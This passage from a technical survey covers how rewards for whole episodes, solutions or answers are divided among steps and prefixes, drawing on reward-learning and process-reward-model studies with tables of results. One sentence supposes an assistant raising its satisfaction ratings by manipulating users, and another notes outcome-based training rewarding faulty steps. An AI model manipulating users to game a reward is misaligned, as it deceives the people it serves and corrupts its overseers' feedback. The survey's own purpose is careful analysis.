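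The result is surprising because errors can cancel within an episode. A model that scores one step 5 points too high and a later step 5 points too low still predicts the return perfectly, but a new policy might take the first step without the second. The proof relies on states that many recorded episodes pass through. What happens after such a state doesn't depend on how the agent reached it, so the recordings combine many beginnings with many endings. If the model's error before the state varied between beginnings, the endings couldn't always cancel it, and some predicted returns would be wrong. A model that fits the returns well must therefore make nearly the same error on every route to the state and nearly the opposite error after it. These errors also nearly cancel for a new policy that keeps to well-covered states.

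The theorem guarantees accurate average returns for policies, but the rewards of single segments can still be wrong. Jia and colleagues conclude that step rewards have no significant statistical advantage beyond factors that grow polynomially with episode length. Those factors can still be large. Under this bound, episodes five times as long require 125 times as many recordings for the same accuracy.

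The guarantee also requires that the true reward be among the candidates, that the recordings cover every policy training might choose (or only the best one, in a more cautious version of the method), and that the state contain everything that affects the reward. If the state has to include the entire history, as it does when a language model writes text piece by piece, covering every state means covering every trajectory, and the improvement disappears.

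For rankings, Jia and colleagues prove a similar bound with an extra factor of Ve^{2V}, where V is the range of possible returns in Bradley–Terry units. At V = 3, enough for the best trajectory to beat the worst 95% of the time, the factor is about 1,200. They consider this exponential growth a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. When one trajectory nearly always wins, it is hard to tell from the labels how much better it is.

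If researchers can restart an episode from any point, they can measure a step's contribution more directly by playing out the rest many times. Jia and colleagues prove that an action's advantage over any fixed policy works as a step reward, just as the optimal advantage does. This advantage is how much the action improves on the policy's average return from the same state. Rewarding each step with the expected return after it, however, can lead to a worse policy.

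### Treasure without the key

In Early and colleagues' key-and-treasure task, each step in the treasure zone earns 1 point if the agent has the key and 0 otherwise. The recorded state includes only the agent's position.

Two 20-step clips can show an agent standing at the same positions in the treasure zone but have different returns: 20 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't. No model given only the clip can score both correctly, even if it trains on unlimited, error-free labels for the clips themselves. If the two cases are equally common, the score with the lowest squared error is 10, which is off by 10 for each clip. The clip in which the agent fetches the key has a return of 0, although the agent needs the key to earn anything from the treasure.

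Early and colleagues' networks carry the missing history in a hidden state h:

$$h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t),\qquad \hat R=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1})$$

Training fits the update rule δ and the reward $\hat r$ together. The researchers compared three networks with this kind of memory. The first summarises the whole episode and predicts the return from the summary. It doesn't output step rewards, so they calculated each one afterwards as the change in predicted return from adding one more step. The second outputs a reward at each step and is trained on their sum. The third also feeds the current state and action directly to its output layer, which leaves the memory free to store history.

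The table shows mean squared errors for the key task and a toy problem called Dial. In Dial, each item turns a hidden dial up or down, and its reward is the dial's reading times a number on the item.

| Network | Key: return | Key: step reward | Dial: return | Dial: step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 | 5.489 | 0.954 |
| Summary of the episode | 0.360 | 0.010 | 0.434 | 0.244 |
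| Step rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 | 0.111 | 0.026 |
| Step rewards with direct input | 0.391 | 0.001 | 0.121 | 0.022 |

On the key task, the summary network predicted returns best, but its step rewards were about as bad on average as those of the network without memory. Choosing a model by return error would have meant choosing one whose step rewards were ten times worse than the best model's.

The difference also affected agents trained on each network's rewards. In a modified version of the game Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover. The summary network again had the lowest return error, but its agents and the second network's agents almost never earned anything for hovering. The third network's agents peaked at about 200 points for hovering. Across all five tasks, the third network produced the best agents. They came close to agents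 trained with the true reward and the true hidden state, and outperformed them in two tasks.

Agents that received the true reward but no hidden state did poorly, because their inputs did not show whether they held the key. An agent trained with a reward model that has memory therefore needs access to that memory.

Early and colleagues also imitated mistakes by swapping up to half of the labels between episodes. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% before the third network did as badly as the memoryless one did with correct labels. But all the labels were exact numerical returns from a script, for several thousand trajectories per task, which is far more information than a person supplies by ranking a dozen episodes. The researchers also limited the memory to two numbers because they knew that two would be enough.

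### Learning which moments count

Kim and colleagues combined memory with human comparisons in the Preference Transformer. People compared segments directly, so the model had to infer the shares of steps within a segment rather than of segments within an episode, but the identification problem is the same. The model replaces the plain sum of rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted one:

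$$\hat R(A)=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on the steps up to $t$, while the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment, and the weights add up to 1. Kim and colleagues introduced the weights because people are very sensitive to remarkable moments, such as a robot flipping over.

They learned rewards from the same human labels in three ways, then used each to train agents on stored recordings. The table shows these agents' average scores, along with those of agents trained with the task's own reward.

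| Tasks | No memory | Memory, equal weights | Preference Transformer | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Running and hopping | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The largest gain was in the mazes, but it deserves some caution. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) excluded these mazes from its tests because other researchers had reported a critical bug. The comparison also changes both the type of network and the weighting, so it doesn't show how much the weighting contributed.

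When training the agent, Kim and colleagues drop the weights and use only $\hat r_t$, which adds a second ambiguity. Suppose two steps contribute 0.9 and 0.1 to a segment's score. The model could give them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 with a reward of 1 each, or equal weights of 0.5 with rewards of 1.8 and 0.2. Both versions predict the same preference, but the agent receives equal rewards for the two steps in the first case and very different rewards in the second.

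Weights trained only on the overall label can also do worse than no weights, as plain attention did on the skill videos described earlier. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that with too few labels, many reward functions fit the data and the choice among them is arbitrary. They guide the choice with a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the steps so far. Its attention weights show which steps it relies on, and they treat those steps as the important ones. If the reward model gives a segment a total of $\hat G$ and step t has importance $\alpha_t$, an extra loss pulls that step's reward towards $\alpha_t\hat G$.

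When a script compared segments by their true reward, the method raised the average normalised success rate on robot-arm tasks from 0.56 for PEBBLE, which it builds on, to 0.66. On simulated walking and running, the normalised return rose from 0.48 to 0.59. With equal shares instead of importance weights, the method did about as well as PEBBLE, and in some cases better, so most of the gain came from the weights. On a window-opening task, the method did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong.

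Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that a step that matters for prediction may not matter to a person. If a car runs a red light on an empty road, the light does little to help predict where the car will be a second later, but it could determine how a viewer judges the driving. The targets are also crude. Every step in a segment gets a target with the same sign as the segment's total, which pushes the reward for a single blunder in a good segment towards a positive value. When the researchers let the extra loss dominate training, the agent learned nothing.

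### Scoring by resemblance

Rajaram and colleagues' method, SARA, computes the reward at each step without dividing a total. It pools all the winners from the compared pairs into one set and all the losers into another. It then trains a network to turn random halves of each set into lists of numbers, so that two halves of the same set get similar lists and halves of opposite sets get different ones. The reward at step t is the similarity between the recording up to that step and the set of winners.

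They measured how well the step rewards of SARA and the Preference Transformer (PT) correlate with the environment's rewards, and how well agents trained on those step rewards perform. The table shows the results for human labels without added errors, averaged over eight runs.

| Recordings | Correlation, PT | Correlation, SARA | Agent, PT | Agent, SARA | Agent, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
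| Hopper, mixed quality | 0.04 | 0.39 | 74.5 | 84.7 | 92.3 |
| Hopper, with expert | −0.09 | 0.55 | 89.6 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| Walker, mixed quality | 0.34 | 0.73 | 74.4 | 78.2 | 77.5 |
| Walker, with expert | 0.50 | 0.84 | 109.7 | 108.4 | 107.6 |
| Kitchen, partial | 0.22 | 0.39 | 59.5 | 64.8 | 44.9 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 0.01 | 0.06 | 53.3 | 50.5 | 54.0 |

On the Hopper recordings that include an expert, the Preference Transformer's step rewards barely correlated with the true ones, yet the agent trained on the model's rewards scored higher than the agent trained on the true rewards. An agent that learns from stored recordings stays close to the recorded behaviour, so good recordings can make up for a poor reward. A good agent is therefore weak evidence that the model has divided the credit correctly. Low correlation doesn't prove the division is wrong either, because step rewards that differ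 greatly from the true ones, such as advantages, can lead to the same behaviour.

SARA handled label errors better than the Preference Transformer. When Rajaram and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels for the first Hopper dataset, the Preference Transformer's agent fell to 49.8 while SARA's stayed at 82.9. Across six tasks and four error rates, SARA beat the Preference Transformer in 16 of 24 cases. The reported p-value of 0.0065 overstates the certainty because results for the same task at different error rates aren't independent.

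Like copied labels, scoring by resemblance would probably favour event B in the ten-episode example. Breaking up the pairs also discards information, because a good segment that lost to an excellent one goes into the same set as the failures.

### Weighting whole segments

*PAWS* (2026) starts from a mismatch in most of these methods. They train the model using only the sum of its scores along a segment, but the agent relies on the score of each step. With 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, at most 500 bits of human judgment have to determine the scores of up to 64,000 steps.

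The method first trains a network A to score steps, using the Bradley–Terry loss on their sums. It then trains the policy π to imitate the recorded actions and gives more weight to those from better segments, by maximising

$$\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t\in\tau}\exp\!\left(\frac{A(\tau)}{\beta}\right)\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where A(τ) is the total score of segment τ, and a smaller β favours the best segments more strongly. Every action in a segment gets the same weight. PAWS therefore copies a label after all, but it copies the model's score for the segment to the actions instead of copying a person's verdict to the reward model.

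The researchers compared segment weights with step weights, which weight each action by its own score. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 comparisons, segment weights led to success in 78% of attempts, and step weights in 63% or 67%, depending on the type of network. With only 50 comparisons, segment weights reached 51% or 52% and step weights 40% or 44%. Step weights then did worse than imitating all the recordings equally without using any preferences, which reached 46%.

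In another test, they trained the scores once on 64-step segments and then shortened the segments for the policy update. Success fell from 78.2% with 64 steps to 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8. The Preference Transformer, which gives the agent step rewards but uses a different learning algorithm, averaged 73.5% with 500 comparisons. So step rewards can still be useful, but success also depends on how the agent learns from them.

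Most of the labels came from a script that judged actions by how likely an expert policy was to take them. The researchers also asked ten people to compare 50 pairs each for two tasks. On the door-opening task, the two versions of PAWS succeeded 82% and 86% of the time, and the Preference Transformer 77%. On the button-pressing task, the two versions of PAWS succeeded 57% and 56% of the time, and the Preference Transformer 55%, which is too close to tell which method is better.

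The recordings suited segment weights because they came from four policies of different skill. An action's quality therefore tended to match that of the actions around it, and the persistent quality share was probably high. *PAWS* justifies this design as more realistic than adding random noise to an expert's actions, and predicts that step weights would do better under such noise. It also acknowledges that equal weights work less well when a segment mixes good and bad actions.

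## What happens when a verdict on a whole text is given to its parts?

A finished text from a language model is usually easier to judge than any part of it. For example, a program can check the final answer to a maths problem, and a person can pick the better of two replies. Copying such a verdict to part of the text works much better when that part is a prefix (everything from the start up to some point) than when it is a single sentence or step.

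### Ten steps with an error in the seventh

Suppose a solution has ten steps, its first error is in step 7, and its final answer is wrong. If we label every step "wrong" because the final answer is wrong, we mislabel the six correct steps before the error. The label is right for step 7, but steps 8 to 10 are hard to judge. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution that calculates x = 2 when x should be 3, then applies valid algebra to the wrong value.

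Now attach the same label to prefixes. The label on the first six steps together records that one solution with this beginning failed. Other solutions with the same beginning may succeed, and the average of their outcomes approaches

$$V(s_t)=P(\text{the final answer is correct}\mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the problem and the first t steps. Each outcome is an unbiased sample of this probability, so a model trained on copied outcomes learns to forecast success. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, point out that copying an outcome to a prefix does not assert that every step in it is correct.

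Suppose the writer makes an error in 5% of steps and never recovers from one. The forecast chance of success is then 0.95¹⁰ = 60% at the start, rises to 0.95⁴ = 81% after six correct steps, and drops to zero with the error at step 7. A model trained on enough solutions can learn this pattern even though all ten prefixes of our solution are labeled "wrong". *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses this pattern to find errors, judging each step by how much a reward model's score changes from the end of the previous step to the end of the current one.

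A step on its own gives no such forecast, because its label averages over everything that might have come before it. "So x = 6" can be correct in one solution and wrong in another. A sentence like "let me check that again" may be common in solutions that have already gone wrong, and would then get a low score for the same reason that event B got a high one in the ten-episode example. A model given the whole prefix can detect the earlier mistake.

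Prefixes still get credit for what usually follows them. If B comes before A in the ten episodes, the forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when B occurs, because A is now likely. For text from a single language model, this credit is deserved, because the model's next words depend only on the text so far, and inserting B would make A just as likely. If the texts come from several writers, B may only be a sign of a better writer, in which case inserting it into a worse writer's text would not help.

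The forecast also depends on which writer produced the labelled texts. If that writer's error rate fell from 5% to 2% per step, the chance of success after six correct steps would rise from 81% to 92%. Gao and colleagues therefore keep updating their reward model with new text while the language model trains.

### How often does a step deserve a different label?

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues released PRM800K in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It contains about 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 model-written maths solutions. 14.2% of the solutions reached the correct answer, but 73.1% of the steps were correct. Copying each solution's verdict to its steps would mislabel the correct steps in wrong solutions. If right and wrong solutions had the same number of labelled steps on average, these would make up at least 59% of all steps (73.1 − 14.2). If right solutions had twice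 as many, the figure would be at least 48%.

These estimates are original to this reference, and they describe an unusual set of steps. Lightman and colleagues mostly chose wrong solutions that looked convincing, and their labellers nearly always stopped at the first error, so the later steps, for which "wrong" is a more defensible label, are missing. The 73.1% also appears to exclude steps marked "neutral", which are sound but make no progress. Stopping at the first error allows at most one wrong step per solution, or about one label in eleven, so most of the remaining 27% must be neutral. Counting neutral steps as sound would raise the estimates.

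ProcessBench covers complete solutions written by open models from 2024. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first error in each one, and Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts agreed, discarding about 30%. In the two harder sets of problems, many first errors fell between the second and sixth steps. If a nine-step solution with a wrong answer has its first error in that range, labeling every step "wrong" mislabels the one to five sound steps before the error, or 11% to 56% of the total.

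A correct final answer can also cause faulty steps to be labeled as correct. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% had a faulty step on GSM8K, a dataset of school problems, and 18.8% did on MATH, which contains competition problems. The share was 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, which both contain Olympiad-level problems. More data won't remove these errors, because even a perfect forecast of the final answer doesn't measure whether the reasoning was sound.

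### A verdict at every token

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the GSM8K dataset and trained models called verifiers to recognise correct solutions. They generated 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. At test time, they generated 100 solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier scored highest. This helped about as much as making the language model 30 times larger, but verifiers did not help when the training set was small.

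Cobbe and colleagues compared a verifier that predicted the verdict after every token with one that predicted it only at the end. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first but finished ahead, and it was still improving late in training, when the other had begun to overfit. They suggest that predicting at every token pushes the model to judge the reasoning throughout, whereas a single prediction lets it memorise final answers. The game and robot experiments lacked this direct comparison between copying the verdict to each part and not copying it. But the comparison tested how well the verifiers ranked whole solutions, so it doesn't show that the scores along the way were right.

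In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models. For the first, they labelled every step by whether the solution's final answer was correct. For the second, they used human labels for whether the steps so far were correct. On 913 steps from 162 solutions, the first model's predictions matched the human labels more often (85%) than the final-answer labels it was trained to predict (77%).

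The ten-step example shows how this can happen. The forecast is between 63% and 81% after each of the six sound steps, and zero from step 7 on. If we count anything above 50% as "right", the forecast matches the step labels on all ten steps but the copied labels on only four. This result depends on the problems being fairly easy for the writer. If 10% of steps were wrong instead of 5%, the forecasts after the first three sound steps would be 39%, 43% and 48%, so all three would count as "wrong".

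Uesato and colleagues offer a different explanation, that recognising sound steps is easier for a model than working out the final answer. They also warn against generalising from maths, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer. In other settings, bad behaviour may improve the outcome. An assistant could, for example, raise its satisfaction ratings by manipulating users.

Both reward models also helped pick better solutions from 96 candidates. The table gives results for a language model trained to imitate human solutions. The last column covers only solutions with the right final answer.

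| How the solution is chosen | Wrong final answer (%) | Faulty step despite right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Step-trained reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |

The gap between the two reward models is small compared with the disagreement between human raters. The step-trained model also started from the outcome-trained one and learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions, so its score doesn't come from human step labels alone.

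Uesato and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning with only a handful of human solutions as examples. When they selected training solutions by the final answer alone, 12.4% of the trained model's solutions with right answers contained a faulty step. Selecting training solutions with the outcome-trained reward model reduced this to 5.5%. The reward model can improve on its own labels because it averages over many solutions, so a solution that reaches the right answer by luck, despite poor reasoning, need not get a high score.

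Lightman and colleagues found a larger advantage for step labels. On 234 recent exam questions, choosing the best of 100 solutions with a step-trained model gave 72.9% correct answers, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained model that copied the verdict to every token and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models had different training data, so the researchers also trained smaller models on identical solutions, with labels from a large reward model instead of people. Step labels did better at every dataset size, even against whole-solution verdicts from the same large model. Those step labels stopped at the first error, so the only information they added was where the solution went wrong.

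### Preferences between unfinished answers

For open-ended writing, the verdict is usually a preference between two complete answers to the same prompt. Some methods use the resulting reward model to guide a language model as it writes. One of them, ARGS, takes the language model's score for each candidate next token and adds the reward model's score for the text so far with that token included. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained only on complete answers may give unfinished ones any score. It could, for example, rank complete answers perfectly but score every unfinished one zero, giving the language model no guidance until the last token.

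Their remedy is to copy the preference to prefixes. If answer A beat answer B, the first i tokens of A count as better than the first i tokens of B, for every length i. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, they prove that the scores of two prefixes a and b satisfy

$$\Lambda\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big)=P(\text{the answer beginning with }a\text{ wins}\mid a,b)$$

where Λ is the logistic function. This is again a forecast. It concerns which finished answer people will prefer, and nobody has to compare two half-written replies, which Rashid and colleagues acknowledge would be hard.

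The equation holds exactly only if the winning probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry model, and averages over many possible endings need not fit it. The proof also covers prefixes of different lengths, but the loss compares only prefixes of equal length, so adding a different constant to all scores at each length would leave it unchanged. This doesn't matter for choosing the next token, because all the candidates are equally long, but it would matter to anyone who used the change in score as a reward.

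Rashid and colleagues compared the two kinds of training without changing the language model. A separate reward model scored 100 finished texts per task. In the last two columns, the program always picks the highest-scoring token, so the comparison isolates the reward model's training better than the paper's main results do.

| Task | No guidance | Trained on full answers | Trained on prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
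| Summaries | −0.11 | 1.57 | 2.06 |
| Dialogue | −1.42 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| General instructions | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Guidance from a reward model trained only on full answers already improved on no guidance, most clearly for summaries, so the model's scores for unfinished text were far from arbitrary in practice. A network trained to recognise good summaries can probably also give a sensible score to a summary that is mostly written. Copying the full-answer preferences to partial answers improved the summaries further, but by less than two standard errors, and made no difference to dialogue.

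Using more prefixes helped up to a point. Rashid and colleagues' method chooses tokens at random in proportion to the combined scores. Its average reward was 1.64 when they took as many prefixes as there were full answers in the summary dataset, 2.36 with twice as many, and 2.23 with three times as many. The last two differ by less than a standard error, as we would expect if further cuts from the same answers add little new information.

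### Rewards for segments of an answer

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, learned segment rewards without giving each segment the whole text's preference label. They start a new segment wherever a language model's prediction of the next token is very uncertain, since words in the middle of a phrase tend to be predictable. The reward model scores each segment given all the text before it. They average the scores over each text and use these averages in the Bradley–Terry loss, which makes it a whole-trajectory loss with averages instead of sums.

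They then trained language models by reinforcement learning and measured how often a judge model preferred the trained models' answers to a reference model's, correcting for length. The table shows the results for Phi3-mini, a small model that won 18.9% of the time before this training.

| What the reward model scores | What receives a reward | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | Whole answers | 27.1 |
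| Whole answers | Segments | 14.4 |
| Segments | Whole answers | 27.2 |
| Segments | Segments | 31.1 |

Using a whole-answer reward model on segments left the language model worse than before training, and its answers shrank to less than half their original length. Compared with the summary results, this is much stronger evidence that scores for unfinished text can mislead. But smaller pieces are not always better, since rewards for single tokens gave 27.8% and rewards for sentences 25.6%, both close to the result for whole answers.

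Rescaling the rewards mattered as much as learning them. Yin and colleagues subtract the average reward at each position in the text and divide by the standard deviation at that position. Without rescaling, their method won only 19.6% of the time, and rescaling by one overall average gave 17.3%. One reason may be that the reward model is trained on the average of the segment scores while the language model is trained to maximize their sum, so positive scores would encourage longer answers. Badly scaled scores could also explain some of the damage in the second row of the table. Yin and colleagues didn't test copied preferences, so their results don't show whether averaging is better than copying.

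### Step rewards hidden in a language model

Another approach gets step scores from the reward model's mathematical form. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) define the reward of a text y by comparing two language models, one in training (π_θ) and one left as it was (π_ref):

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

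Here β is a constant and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $y_t$. The reward is positive if training has made the text more likely. Because a text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, the reward splits into a sum of token rewards. Researchers train only on the total reward, using final answers or preferences, and then compute a score for any step. Yuan and colleagues call this score an implicit process reward.

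They prove that the sum up to token t, written $q_t$, satisfies

$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb E\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

where the average is over all the complete texts that the reference model might write from that prefix. This lies between the average reward of those texts and the highest. The proof uses only the fact that the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one, so the equation holds for any two language models, trained or not.

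The equation therefore describes the model's own reward r, and $q_t$ is a useful forecast only if r is accurate for the continuations that the reference model might write. Very few of these can be checked against the training data. After several steps, a prefix typically occurs in just one recorded solution, and its score depends on how the network generalises to unsampled endings. For this reason, Gao and colleagues object that the total only weakly determines the token scores, which may reflect formatting instead of sound reasoning. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's theory is little reassurance either, because the state of a text is its entire history.

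The form of the reward also assumes that the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ equals 1 for every prompt, because $q_0$ is zero at the start of a text. So even when the reference model always solves a problem, the rewards of its possible solutions can't all be positive. This is harmless when we compare two answers to the same prompt, but it can distort training on right-or-wrong labels.

Despite these objections, the method chose good solutions. Yuan and colleagues trained on about 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each, then chose the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three language models. Their best version, trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions, averaged 50.4% accuracy. Math-Shepherd, trained on the same data, averaged 47.8%. It labels each step by continuing from it several times and checking how often the answer is right, so it took about 39 times as much compute as an implicit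 model trained on single solutions. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the implicit model did not improve it. But the probabilities of an ordinary language model, without any of this training, already gave 45.8%, so the training added less than five points.

#### Copying the outcome to every prefix

Gao and colleagues also use the ratio of two language models, but they divide the running sum $q_t$ by the number of tokens so far and train this average to predict the final verdict at every prefix. Each prefix therefore has the final verdict as its target, while the methods they compare theirs with constrain only the total.

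They tested the versions on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first error in a solution or recognise that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with and without errors. The last column shows accuracy when each model chooses among several complete solutions. All three reward models are small, with 0.6 billion parameters each.

| Training label | Finding errors (F1) | Choosing solutions (%) |
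|---|---|---|
| Preference between whole solutions | 27.8 | 25.1 |
| Verdict on the whole solution | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Verdict copied to every prefix | 39.1 | 28.1 |

Copying the verdict on a whole solution to its parts helped much more with finding errors than with choosing solutions, so a test using only whole solutions would not have shown most of the difference. The copied-label version also averages over length and requires a minimum margin between successes and failures, so some of the gain may come from those changes. A language model trained with the copied-label version's scores answered 16.3% of test problems correctly, compared with 14.0% for one trained with scores from whole-solution preferences.

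### Finding the first error from the final answer

A forecast of success can fall before the solver has made an error, for example when the solver chooses a valid but difficult method. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) aims to detect the error itself. It uses the standard assumption of multiple-instance learning, that a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive. Here the bag is a solution and the instances are its prefixes, each of which is positive once it contains an error.

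The usual ways of pooling instance scores break down here because the last prefix contains the entire solution. When the researchers used the highest prefix score as the score for the solution, the model soon learned to judge only the last prefix and gave all the earlier ones the same trivial value. Their method, LCA, uses a weighted average instead:

$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

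where $p_t$ is the predicted probability that prefix t contains an error. Suspicious prefixes count most, but every prefix keeps some weight. With three prefixes scored 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and α = 0.2, the pooled score is 0.87, compared with 0.37 for a plain average.

Jia, Fang and colleagues prove that this loss recovers the correct label for every prefix if α is small enough and, for any set of sound prefixes, the odds that the solution ends up wrong stay below some fixed number. If that number is 9, every kind of sound beginning must lead to success at least 10% of the time. Problems that the writer never solves violate this second condition, as did the fork that never appeared without a spoon in the earlier example. The proof also assumes that a right answer comes from sound reasoning throughout, which is false for about half of the right answers to the Omni-MATH problems. In their maths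 experiments, LCA was better at finding errors and choosing solutions than other models trained only on final answers.

The strongest result of this kind comes from a model that writes out its checks. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model reasons about a solution, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only that last prediction. With just 3,200 labelled solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 85.2 on ProcessBench. It beat every trained step-level reward model in the comparison, as well as GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, which judged the solutions without special training, but it did not beat o1-mini, an older reasoning model.

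This method does not pass the overall verdict down to individual steps. Training reinforces checking the steps because doing so helps predict the outcome. The starting model could already reason at length, and 3,200 verdicts contain at most 3,200 bits, so training probably drew out an existing skill more than it taught a new one.

Other attempts to avoid human step labels have done worse. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low F1 on ProcessBench for a model trained on pseudo-labels (step labels that no person supplied). The paper's own method beat a model trained on step annotations in the same set-up, but a model with large-scale step annotations did best overall. The paper concludes that such annotations remain particularly important for finding errors. The 85.2 from outcomes alone weakens that conclusion, at least for models that reason before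 they judge.

### Agents that search and write code

Language models now also work as agents that run searches, call programs and react to the results. The forecast for a prefix still makes sense as long as the record includes everything the agent has seen. Looking for the first error is less useful, because an agent can run a useless search, notice the mistake and try a better one. The forecast would fall after the first search and rise again after the second, while a "contains an error" label would stay positive to the end.

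*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), which proposes step-level scores for agents, notes that outcome-based training can reward faulty or irrelevant steps if the final answer is correct. Two other recent projects use labels that take more work to produce than a copied verdict, and checked them against human judgments.

In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a model reasons in steps towards a software test that reveals a bug. The researchers label each step by sampling continuations and measuring how often they succeed. The first step counts as good if at least half of its continuations succeed, and labels for later steps depend mostly on progress relative to the step before. People reviewed 450 of these labels and corrected 46, or about 10%. Because they started from the existing labels, they may have disagreed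 less often than if they had labelled the steps from scratch.

*PRO-Step* (2026) trains a reward model for agents that search for information before answering. Another language model, QwQ-32B, judges each step, and the researchers use outcomes to filter the resulting training pairs. When the researchers labeled the steps in 50 trajectories themselves, they agreed with QwQ-32B 84% of the time. They also compared QwQ-32B's labels with those of a stronger language model, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. Reasoning steps made up only 10% of that second check, but the low figure suggests that even direct judgments of these steps can be unreliable without a clear definition of what makes a step useful.
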